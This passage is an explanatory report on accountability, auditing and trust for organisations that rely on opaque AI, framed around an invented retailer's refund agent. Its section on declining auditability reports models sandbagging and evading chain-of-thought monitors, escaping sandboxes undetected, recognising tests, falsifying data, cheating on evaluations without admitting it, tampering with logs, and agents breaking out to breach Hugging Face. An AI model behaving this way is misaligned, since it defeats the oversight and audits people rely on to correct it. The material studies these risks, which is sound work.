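# Accountability, trust and control in organisations that rely on AI they cannot fully audit

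## What do accountability, auditability and trust mean for an organisation that uses AI?

Banks, hospitals, retailers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions that employees used to make, such as who gets a loan or which job applicants are shortlisted. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can trace how an input led to an output well enough to explain a particular decision. An organisation that uses an opaque system still has to answer for what the system does and judge how far to rely on it. Lawyers, auditors, computer scientists and scholars of public administration have written about this problem, often using the same words with different meanings.

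An invented retailer uses an AI agent to decide 10,000 refund claims a day. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, compares the claim with the returns policy, and then pays or refuses. For Christmas the retailer extends its returns window from 30 days to 60. One weekend in January the agent refuses several hundred claims that fall between day 31 and day 60, although it paid identical claims the week before. A customer asks why she did not get her money, the customer service manager asks what went wrong and whether it will happen again, and the consumer regulator asks what the retailer did to prevent it.

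An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in several steps, through tools and accounts, to reach a goal. Most current agents combine a language model with written instructions, some form of memory, and connections to other software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, the IMDA, separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). The refund agent has a small action-space, since it can only read orders, send messages and issue payments. It has a good deal of autonomy within that space, because the retailer sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it.

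### Accountability, responsibility and liability

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of several disciplines, distinguishes two common senses of responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, such as a customer service team's duty to pay valid refunds. Backward-looking responsibility is a causal link to a failure, which people weigh together with ability, knowledge and intention. For example, an engineer might be responsible in this sense if their edit to an AI agent's instructions led to the failure.

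Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who is entitled to ask, and who can judge it and impose consequences. The head of customer service may owe that explanation even if they have never used or worked on the AI system. Managers also separate accountability from doing the work in a RACI matrix, a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Several people can be responsible for an activity, but only one is accountable for it.

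Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty. If the retailer sells in Britain, it is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers.

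Not everyone distinguishes between these terms. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability, and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats both responsibility and liability as parts of accountability. This broad usage makes it easy to miss a case that matters in practice, in which the retailer meets its liability by paying every wronged customer in full but nobody ever explains what happened.

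The narrower usage comes largely from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. Critics of the European Union complained of its "accountability deficits", and Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted a definition precise enough to show whether such a deficit existed. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

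An accountability relationship usually has three stages. In the refund case, the retailer first tells the regulator how many claims the agent refused, on which dates and under which policy. The regulator then questions the account, asking why nobody noticed until Monday. Finally, it judges, and may demand changes, compensation or a fine. Bovens considers the possibility of a sanction essential, even if the forum never imposes one, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences", since an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still obtain redress. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same test to AI and concludes that without a sanction there is no accountability.

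Several worthwhile practices do not meet this test of accountability. Publishing the agent's error rate makes the retailer more transparent, which helps a forum but does not create one. Capping the size of each refund the agent may pay is a form of control, but it does not require anyone to explain anything to anyone. Consulting customers before the launch comes too early, because accountability concerns past conduct.

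Bovens also describes the problem of many eyes, in which an actor faces several forums, each with its own questions and standards. The regulator can fine the retailer and the manager can discipline staff, but the customer has less power, and one who can only fill in a complaint form has almost no forum. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), people who demand explanations or remedies are claiming the standing of a forum, and the organisation may comply, offer a partial change, deflect or refuse.

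The other difficulty is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell whose conduct to examine. A forum can then pursue the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens thinks the last option is the fairest. Pursuing the organisation is easier because the forum does not have to work out who did what, and a regulator would probably take that approach with the retailer.

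*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI agent cannot itself be the accountable actor. Accountability is a status that institutions give to those they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and bear consequences, and software cannot be sued or imprisoned. The paper draws 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and tests them on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent had attacked a software maintainer who rejected its code. It used an invented human identity and nobody could identify its operator, so the only visible actor was the agent, which could not be held accountable. The case study covers one notorious incident, using three public documents, and does not show how common such cases are.

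Cranefield and Oren see more room for agents in the process. In their fictional earthquake scenario, rescue robots tell a human operator why a delivery came late, and the operator changes the rules they follow. That covers Bovens's first stage and some of the second. It also improves the system, which Cranefield and Oren regard as a main purpose of accountability. The refund agent could likewise report which policy it consulted and accept a corrected one. The retailer would still have to face the consequences, and a retailer that tells a customer "the system refused your claim" is blaming something that cannot answer to her. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "accountability sink" for a bureaucracy or algorithm that absorbs blame in this way.

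### Who can see what

The retailer did not build its agent alone. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, trace a chain from the developer of the model, through one or more companies that adapt it, to the organisation that uses it and the person who feels the effect. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, calls the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name the provider, and the organisation that uses the system in its own work the deployer. (Reed and colleagues reserve "deployer" for the company in the middle, which is more often called an integrator.) In the refund case the chain looks like this:

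| Party | Part in the refund case | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | Training data, known weaknesses of the model | How the retailer uses the model |
| Integrator | Builds the refund agent on the model and sells it | Its own instructions to the agent, data on the agent's use | The developer's training data and any instructions the developer added |
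| Deployer (the retailer) | Puts the agent to work on claims | The returns policy, the claims, the complaints | Weaknesses that companies further up know about |
| Person affected (the customer) | Receives the refusal | The refusal and any reason given with it | Everything else |

A cloud company that hosts the model may also hold usage data, but according to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), its customers often expect it to keep that data private. Each company in the chain can add its own standing instructions to a language model, but according to *Position is Power* (2025), each can see only the instructions it wrote.

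So nobody has complete information, and Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the deployer may never learn of a risk. Companies keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may appear only when the parts are combined. Suppose the integrator's instructions mention a 30-day window as an example, the retailer's policy document gives 60 days, and the model usually, though not always, follows the document. Each company could defend its own contribution, but the customers would still lose money.

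*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes recruitment platforms that can withhold the applicant data employers need for compulsory audits. Without that data, nobody can establish whether discrimination began in the platform's filter or the employer's own tools, and each party can claim to comply while the combined system discriminates.

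### Auditability and its neighbours

An audit is a systematic, independent examination of evidence against a standard fixed beforehand. Auditability is how far an independent person can examine a system's data, decisions and processes and reach a sound judgement on them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability, with which people often confuse it. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Explainability is how far people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Both help an auditor, but a system can be auditable without being explainable, provided that the auditor has access to documents, logs and traceable data.

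Verifiability is how far someone can check whether a single output is right or wrong, regardless of what they know about how the system produced it. Monitoring is ongoing observation of a system in use, so that people notice when its behaviour changes.

The refund agent shows how verification, monitoring and auditing differ. Anyone with the order date and the policy can verify that its refusals on day 45 are wrong. Its refusals of claims for damaged goods are much harder to verify if the only evidence is a blurred photograph. Monitoring the daily refusal rate might have revealed the bad weekend by Saturday night, but it could not have shown which refusals were wrong. If the retailer has kept every claim, decision and version of the instructions, an auditor can establish how many customers lost money and when the trouble started, even if nobody learns why the model behaved as it did.

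Two cases in Verma and colleagues' chapter illustrate the same point with real people. American courts used COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Its formula was secret, but journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants later did. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white ones. The company disputed the charge of bias, and outsiders could not inspect the formula to settle the matter.

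From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO, by contrast, used a simple set of rules to pick students for checks on their grants, based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Anyone could have explained the rules, but they indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. Outside auditors showed this once DUO gave them data and documents, and the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students. A system that people can explain may therefore do harm for a decade if nobody audits it.

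Language models provide a further kind of evidence, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that many AI models write before they answer or act. For a refused claim, it might read "bought 41 days ago, window is 30 days, refuse". This text may well help an investigator find the confusion over the two windows. But the IMDA warns that it may not be a faithful explanation of what the agent did, and Reed and colleagues go further, arguing that such an account has no necessary connection with the truth. An auditor can treat it as a lead to follow up, but not as an established reason for the decision.

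### Trust and the evidence for it

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how dependable a system is on a given task. The retailer may have good grounds to let the agent refund unopened goods but not to let the same agent judge photographs. To know which tasks it can trust the agent with, the retailer needs assurance. Assurance is evidence, usually from someone independent, that a system or its controls work as stated.

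A record of good results is weaker assurance than it seems. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model by random allocation, so it can compare results with and without it. It also records when doctors overrule the model, monitors for drift, and keeps a trail that an outsider can check. Hospital B let doctors use the model as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. The paper's rule is to take decision D only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D), meaning that the confidence supported by evidence E exceeds a threshold τ, which rises with the stakes. Hospital A's evidence may meet a threshold that Hospital B's does not. The formula is only a way to organise one's thinking, because the paper gives neither a method for measuring confidence nor a value for the threshold.

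Hospital A's evidence does not explain how the model reaches a diagnosis, but other writers do ask for an explanation. Cranefield and Oren report that Winikoff, a computer scientist, thinks people need three things before they can trust an autonomous system: a way to seek recourse, testing that shows the system behaves as it should, and the system's ability to explain itself when a decision hurts someone. The retailer could provide the first two today. Whether they are enough without the third probably depends on the stakes. A lost refund is a far easier case than a missed tumour, because the retailer can still pay the refund a week late.

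### The older arrangement

Before it had the agent, the retailer would have run a returns desk. Written rules set out which claims to pay. A named employee decided each claim and filed the papers with the reason for the decision. A supervisor reviewed some of the files, and internal auditors from outside the desk compared a sample with the rules. These were all internal controls, meaning rules, limits or checks inside an organisation that prevent or detect errors. Banks, hospitals and ministries used similar controls, and regulators relied on them. According to Reed and colleagues, regulation is based on the assumption that the people who carry out an activity know its risks, can control them, and can explain a failure afterwards.

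Most of this still works when the system is opaque. The retailer still has its rules, and it can keep better files than any clerk did. But there is no longer a person who applied the rule to the case and could later explain how. The supervisor's review of reasons, the auditors' sample and the manager's account to the regulator all depended on that person. When the agent applies the rule and refuses a request, the file contains no reason that anyone can rely on.

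Clerks were opaque too. They forgot things, had prejudices and made up tidy reasons after the event, yet employers have always answered for them. Reed and colleagues argue that an AI agent is less predictable than an employee because it does not decide as people do, and its attitude to risk may differ from the organisation's in ways that are hard to detect. A manager could also ask a clerk follow-up questions and expect the conversation to change how the clerk worked. Even so, AI should be compared with fallible clerks.

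Shabad (2026) argues in *The three-year test* that to answer for a decision, someone must have been its author, and that a complete audit trail does not supply one. The proposed test is whether a senior leader could defend a significant decision three years later, without documents and under hostile questioning. Shabad's example is the Danske Bank money-laundering scandal, in which the Danish regulator found that poor records of decision-making had left the bank's board and executives unable to answer some of its questions. However, those decisions were made by humans and the regulator criticised the documentation, so the case supports the need for good records at least as strongly as the need for human authorship.

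No manager could have passed the test for one refund among 10,000 a day, whether or not clerks handled them. The test fits the decision to give this agent this task, with certain limits and based on certain evidence. Someone at the retailer made that decision and can be asked about it.

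## Why are AI systems becoming harder to audit?

Auditing an AI system has become harder for three reasons. Newer models write down less of the reasoning behind their answers, AI agents do so much work that nobody can read the whole record of it, and the companies that build and sell these systems do not tell customers everything they know about them. The retailer may face all three problems at once, but its options differ for each. It can ask a supplier for reasoning the supplier has withheld, but not for reasoning the agent never wrote down.

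Suppose the integrator moves the refund agent to a newer model in the spring. The old model wrote a few lines of reasoning before each decision, like the note about 41 days and a 30-day window that would have helped an investigator in January. The new model makes fewer mistakes but records no reasoning for most claims, so the retailer has less evidence of how they were decided.

### Where an overseer can look

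*Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation, concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. Oversight here means auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities.

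A summary of AISI's report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places where an overseer can look: internal activations, the chain of thought, external actions and messages between agents. Internal activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. External actions are what the model does through its tools. Messages between agents show how several AI systems divide up work and pass on instructions.

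According to Taylor's (2026) online summary of *Loss of Oversight*, the chain of thought is currently the most informative of these. Actions provide a minimum level of oversight where the harm is obvious. If the refund agent pays £5,000 for a £50 kettle, the payment log is enough to show the error. But if it turns down slightly more claims from one group of customers than from another, no single action looks wrong. Researchers can monitor activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a particular pattern in them. Some companies have begun to use simple probes in production, but more ambitious ways of reading a model's internals remain experimental. Agents mostly store their memories and exchange messages in text that people can read, but future systems may use numerical formats that people cannot.

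The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. Some have already begun, such as models recognising a test and adjusting their behaviour. Others are forecasts, and the experts disagreed about several of them. One dispute concerns latent reasoning, in which a model does all its reasoning in its internal state and never puts it into text. If developers adopt this design widely, overseers will lose their best source of evidence. The experts also disagreed about whether watching actions, and being able to block or undo suspicious ones, is enough to prevent harm. This matters a great deal to deployers because actions are the one thing they can always watch for themselves. Other disagreements were over the value of honeypots, which are staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and over whether a model that learns in training to be open about its reasoning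 will stay open in real work.

*Loss of Oversight* relies more on informed judgement than on measurement. According to AISI's summary, existing techniques "largely work well" for today's systems, and Taylor personally considers oversight "pretty decent" at the moment. The paper warns that this may not last. The techniques work because today's models reason in readable text and have only a limited ability to game tests, and future models may not share these traits.

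### Reasoning that stays unwritten

By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI had tested new models before release and found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. An auditor who reviews the system a year later reads the same record as the monitor did, so anything the monitor couldn't see there is usually missing for the auditor too.

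One of the tests measures how much a model can work out "in its head". Researchers give it competition mathematics problems, stop it from writing any working, and estimate how long a strong student would need for the hardest problems it can still solve. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while no model that AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results and risks, gives an earlier AISI estimate of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI adds that Astra may have been trained on some of the problems, which would inflate its score.

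The independent analysis *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and estimated 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Although the exact number is uncertain, the jump is clear. A refund claim takes a clerk a few minutes, so a model like Astra could probably decide most such claims without writing out any reasoning.

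The second measurement is how far a model can control the reasoning it does write. OpenAI added an instruction about the chain of thought to standard benchmark problems, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters, and counted how often the model followed it. Longer texts are harder to control, so the fair comparison is between texts of similar length. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Astra led on each of the three question-answering benchmarks behind these results and for all eight types of instruction. In AISI's own test, Astra kept to the constraint in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol.

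Writing in lower-case letters is harmless, but a model that can write its reasoning to order could also leave out the part that an overseer most needs. For this reason, OpenAI had described models' poor control over their reasoning as "good news" in March 2026. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a success rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking at that time, but on texts of 10,000 characters, so the figure is hard to compare with Astra's. The March research also found that more reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, made models worse at controlling their reasoning, whereas Astra's control increased during that stage.

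OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines why models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor, using two indicators, the ability to solve problems without written reasoning and the ability to control the reasoning text. The first ability improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, which is measured by lower perplexity. Some architectural changes also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. OpenAI calls both indicators imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

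If that is right, the loss of written reasoning comes largely from the same improvements that make models useful, and developers cannot easily prevent it through training. Cost also discourages long written reasoning. The Russian business magazine Инк cites an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. A company that handles millions of requests may not want to pay for that, though the retailer, with 10,000 claims a day, might be willing to.

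None of this shows that models are hiding things in ordinary use. Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's trials, models with more control over their text were no better at getting past a monitor. In others, Astra was much better at it than Sol. When OpenAI instructed the models to do badly on a test deliberately and avoid detection, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's cases and nearly all of Sol's. But when the hidden task was hard enough to require written reasoning, a monitor with access to the full record caught Astra every time.

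Tests of monitors that see a model's actions but not its reasoning also gave mixed results. AISI instructed models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a system can reach, while such a monitor watched them. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. However, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. OpenAI found that a monitor restricted to actions did better on Astra than on Sol across its standard evaluations, partly because Astra was worse at concealing what it had done.

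A model's written reasoning was never a complete account of how it reached its answer. In April 2025 Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that this test is too strict, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test counted as faithful by other measures. An incomplete chain of thought is still more useful to an auditor than an empty one, which leaves nothing to dispute.

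### Tests that models recognise

An auditor who cannot follow a system's reasoning can still test its decisions. The retailer might send its agent 500 invented claims and compare the decisions with the returns policy. This is informative only if the agent treats invented claims the way it treats real ones. If every test customer is called Jane Smith and every order number ends in 000, the agent may recognise the test, and the retailer then learns how it behaves when it expects to be checked.

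Models now often consider whether they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs. Exame reports that OpenAI found that six models voiced this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. These figures include only suspicions that a model wrote down, so they may fall as models write less, even if the suspicions do not become less common.

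Test results are harder to interpret when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

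A model that recognises a test does not always behave better in it. According to OpenAI's system card, it may be careless because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина reports in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) that models that reasoned more about how evaluators would grade them followed warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests. An auditor therefore cannot correct a test score just by subtracting a margin for worse behaviour in real use.

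Making tests out of real work is a better approach. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each complete it. A monitoring system flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. The models still sometimes suspected a test. Astra showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The retailer could do something similar with real claims from last year.

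### More work than anyone can read

If a reviewer at a retailer needs two minutes to read the record of one AI refund decision, reading 10,000 records takes about 333 hours, or a full working day for about 42 people. Reviewing every decision could therefore take as much labour as the automation saved.

Refund claims are short, but an agent that writes software or does research may take hundreds of steps on a single task. Инк reports on a letter that AISI's leaders sent to the British prime minister in November 2026. According to the letter, the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The letter warns that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher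 who reached a similar view after analysing the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that using one AI agent to monitor another is already typical.

AI agents do not reliably report their own misconduct, so auditors cannot rely on self-reports to reduce how much they have to read. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each. All five cheated, meaning they broke a task's rules or took a shortcut it did not allow. When AISI asked them afterwards, they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. They often wrote no reasoning about the step where they cheated. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, and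 it found that more capable models did not cheat more.

However, there is a good argument that AI work can be more auditable than human work. A clerk at the old returns desk left a form, a signature and perhaps a line of explanation, while an agent can leave the customer's message, the version of the policy it consulted, every order it looked up, every payment and the time of each step, so nobody has to rely on its memory. The retailer can also search these records. It can list every claim refused between day 31 and day 60 in January in seconds, which might take weeks with paper files.

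The retailer can also rerun an agent's work, or come close to it. It can give the agent the same queue and policy folder it had last January, change one sentence in the folder, and see what the agent decides, which would be impossible with a clerk. OpenAI has replayed Codex tasks on a large scale, although the copy was not perfect. When a judging model had to pick the genuine version from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

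Organisations can also use records of past events to test safeguards built later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI ran the log of the Hugging Face break-in through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert at the point in the log about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

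This argument depends on someone keeping the records and keeping the agent away from them. OpenAI has reported agents that tried to alter their own logs, though the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that any had succeeded in tampering with the reasoning text. A complete log also works best for questions that somebody has already thought to ask. The retailer can search for refusals inside the returns window because it knows that those are wrong. A colleague at the next desk might notice if a clerk began treating customers with poor English more harshly. If the agent does this, the evidence will be in the log, but no search will find it until someone suspects the problem.

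### What the developer sees and the customer does not

A large AI developer has far better tools for overseeing its models than a customer does. OpenAI's monitoring begins with probes on the model's activations. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript and decide whether to alert a person. In September 2026, a model reached the open internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. The move of probes from research into a working monitoring system is a real advance for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

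The retailer benefits from this monitoring but does not see it, because its integrator reaches the model through the developer's online service. The two ends of the chain compare roughly as follows on AISI's four places to look.

| Place to look | Model developer | Deployer (the retailer) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | Can run probes on them | Nothing, unless it runs a model on its own computers |
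| Chain of thought | The full text | Often a summary, and sometimes nothing |
| Actions | Tool calls that pass through its service | Every order lookup and payment, and what happened to the customer afterwards |
| Messages between agents | Messages within its own systems | Messages within the retailer's systems, but not within a supplier's |

Even the reasoning summaries are unreliable. When AISI tested Astra through the service that ordinary customers use, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. AISI warned that these gaps could undermine any monitoring that depends on the summaries. The share might well be lower for refund decisions, which are much shorter, but the retailer has no published figure for them.

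Official bodies also have trouble getting access. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI said made its evaluation less effective and harder to compare with others. The November letter to the prime minister says that outsiders often cannot verify whether developers keep to their own safety limits. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file their assessments of monitorability with the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, as The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains, but retailers do not receive these filings.

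Customers can read a developer's system card, and OpenAI describes Astra's weaknesses frankly in its own. But the card covers the model in general, while the retailer needs to know about one agent that also depends on an integrator's instructions and a returns policy. The developer may see an instruction to pay £40 on an order, but only the retailer knows whether the shopper was entitled to the money.

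The retailer can also count the decisions that arrive without reasoning and check whether the number jumps after a change of model. It could not tell from the count alone whether the model had written no reasoning or a supplier had stopped passing it on.

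## Who inside the organisation answers for a failed AI decision?

Business leaders disagree about who should answer for a failed AI decision. In October 2026 the Wharton School published a survey of more than 1,000 managers, directors, executives, owners and founders. About a quarter held the employee using the AI responsible for a "consequential" error, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* Around 10% blamed the AI vendor and about as many were unsure.

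The survey is the fourth in a yearly series, and Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes it as the first to compare leaders' views with those of junior and mid-level employees. Press accounts differ on an important detail, the employee's role. Entrepreneur refers to the employee "using" the tool, while Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper article based on Bloomberg's reporting, refers to the employee who deployed it. Those may be different people, and nobody at the retailer uses the refund agent the way an employee uses a chatbot.

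The leaders may also have had simpler systems in mind. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, 48% of the managers let AI do work that a person must approve, 35% use it only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it work autonomously with monitoring or spot checks. Blaming the employee makes sense if the employee approved a bad draft, but the refund agent works autonomously, like the AI in the last group. Jeremy Korst, who helped to lead the study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often say they have never thought about it.

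Other surveys found similar disagreement. In one by the software company Avalara, 23% said that nobody was responsible when an agent failed or that it was unclear who was, and only 16% chose the executive who had approved the investment (Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*). In another, commissioned by Workato, three in four American IT executives expected their department's leaders to take the blame, although six in ten said that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in their organisation (UAI Notícias' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026)). Workato sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if executives worry about them.

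### Why blame is hard to place

Suppose that the integrator's 30-day example was only one cause of the bad weekend in January. An employee at the retailer had changed the returns policy to 60 days without asking anyone to retest the agent. The customer service manager had agreed that nobody would watch the refusal rate at weekends, and the risk team had approved the launch in the autumn, when the returns window was still 30 days. If any of them had acted differently, the failure might not have happened, but none of them decided to refuse a valid claim.

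Dennis Thompson (1980), an American political theorist, named this the "problem of many hands" in writing about the moral responsibility of government officials. He thought the usual solutions, blaming whoever was at the top or blaming everyone together, both distorted the idea of responsibility. Blaming only the organisation has the same defect, because it treats careless and careful members alike.

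Thompson preferred to hold individuals responsible if their act or omission was one of the causes of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) shows that many familiar excuses fail these tests. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" would excuse everyone if it excused anyone. Negligent ignorance is no excuse either, and executives who did not foresee a particular mistake are still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The risk team could not have predicted a confusion between two numbers in January, but it should have known that policies change at Christmas. Even so, Thompson accepts that individual faults often add up to much less than the harm an organisation does.

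A deeper objection is that for some machines there may be nobody to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. With an ordinary machine, the manual describes what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. A learning machine does not fit this scheme because its behaviour changes with experience.

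Matthias's example is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and adjusts itself to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings since it left the factory, and the building's operator gave no command that caused it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. Most language models do not retrain themselves while they work, so the refund agent differs from the lift in that respect. But Matthias also argued that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, and this applies fully to the agent.

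The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) how blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the person nearest the system, who had little control over what it did. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

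In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A person in a moral crumple zone can be at fault, as Vasquez was, and still be treated unfairly because they also take the blame of people who had more control.

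Records can also shift blame towards the most visible person or company. Agents that employees build often run on their creator's login, so the logs show the employee and not the agent, according to Nudge Security data in Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) argues that where several companies' agents work together, each company may hold a log showing that it was not at fault, and the blame falls on whoever the victim can see. Entrepreneur reports that an employee at an American retailer automated customer emails and made a mistake in the instructions. In under six hours the bot sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers. The employee wrote the faulty instruction, but somebody else allowed one employee's bot to email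 that many people without a limit.

### Answering for a role

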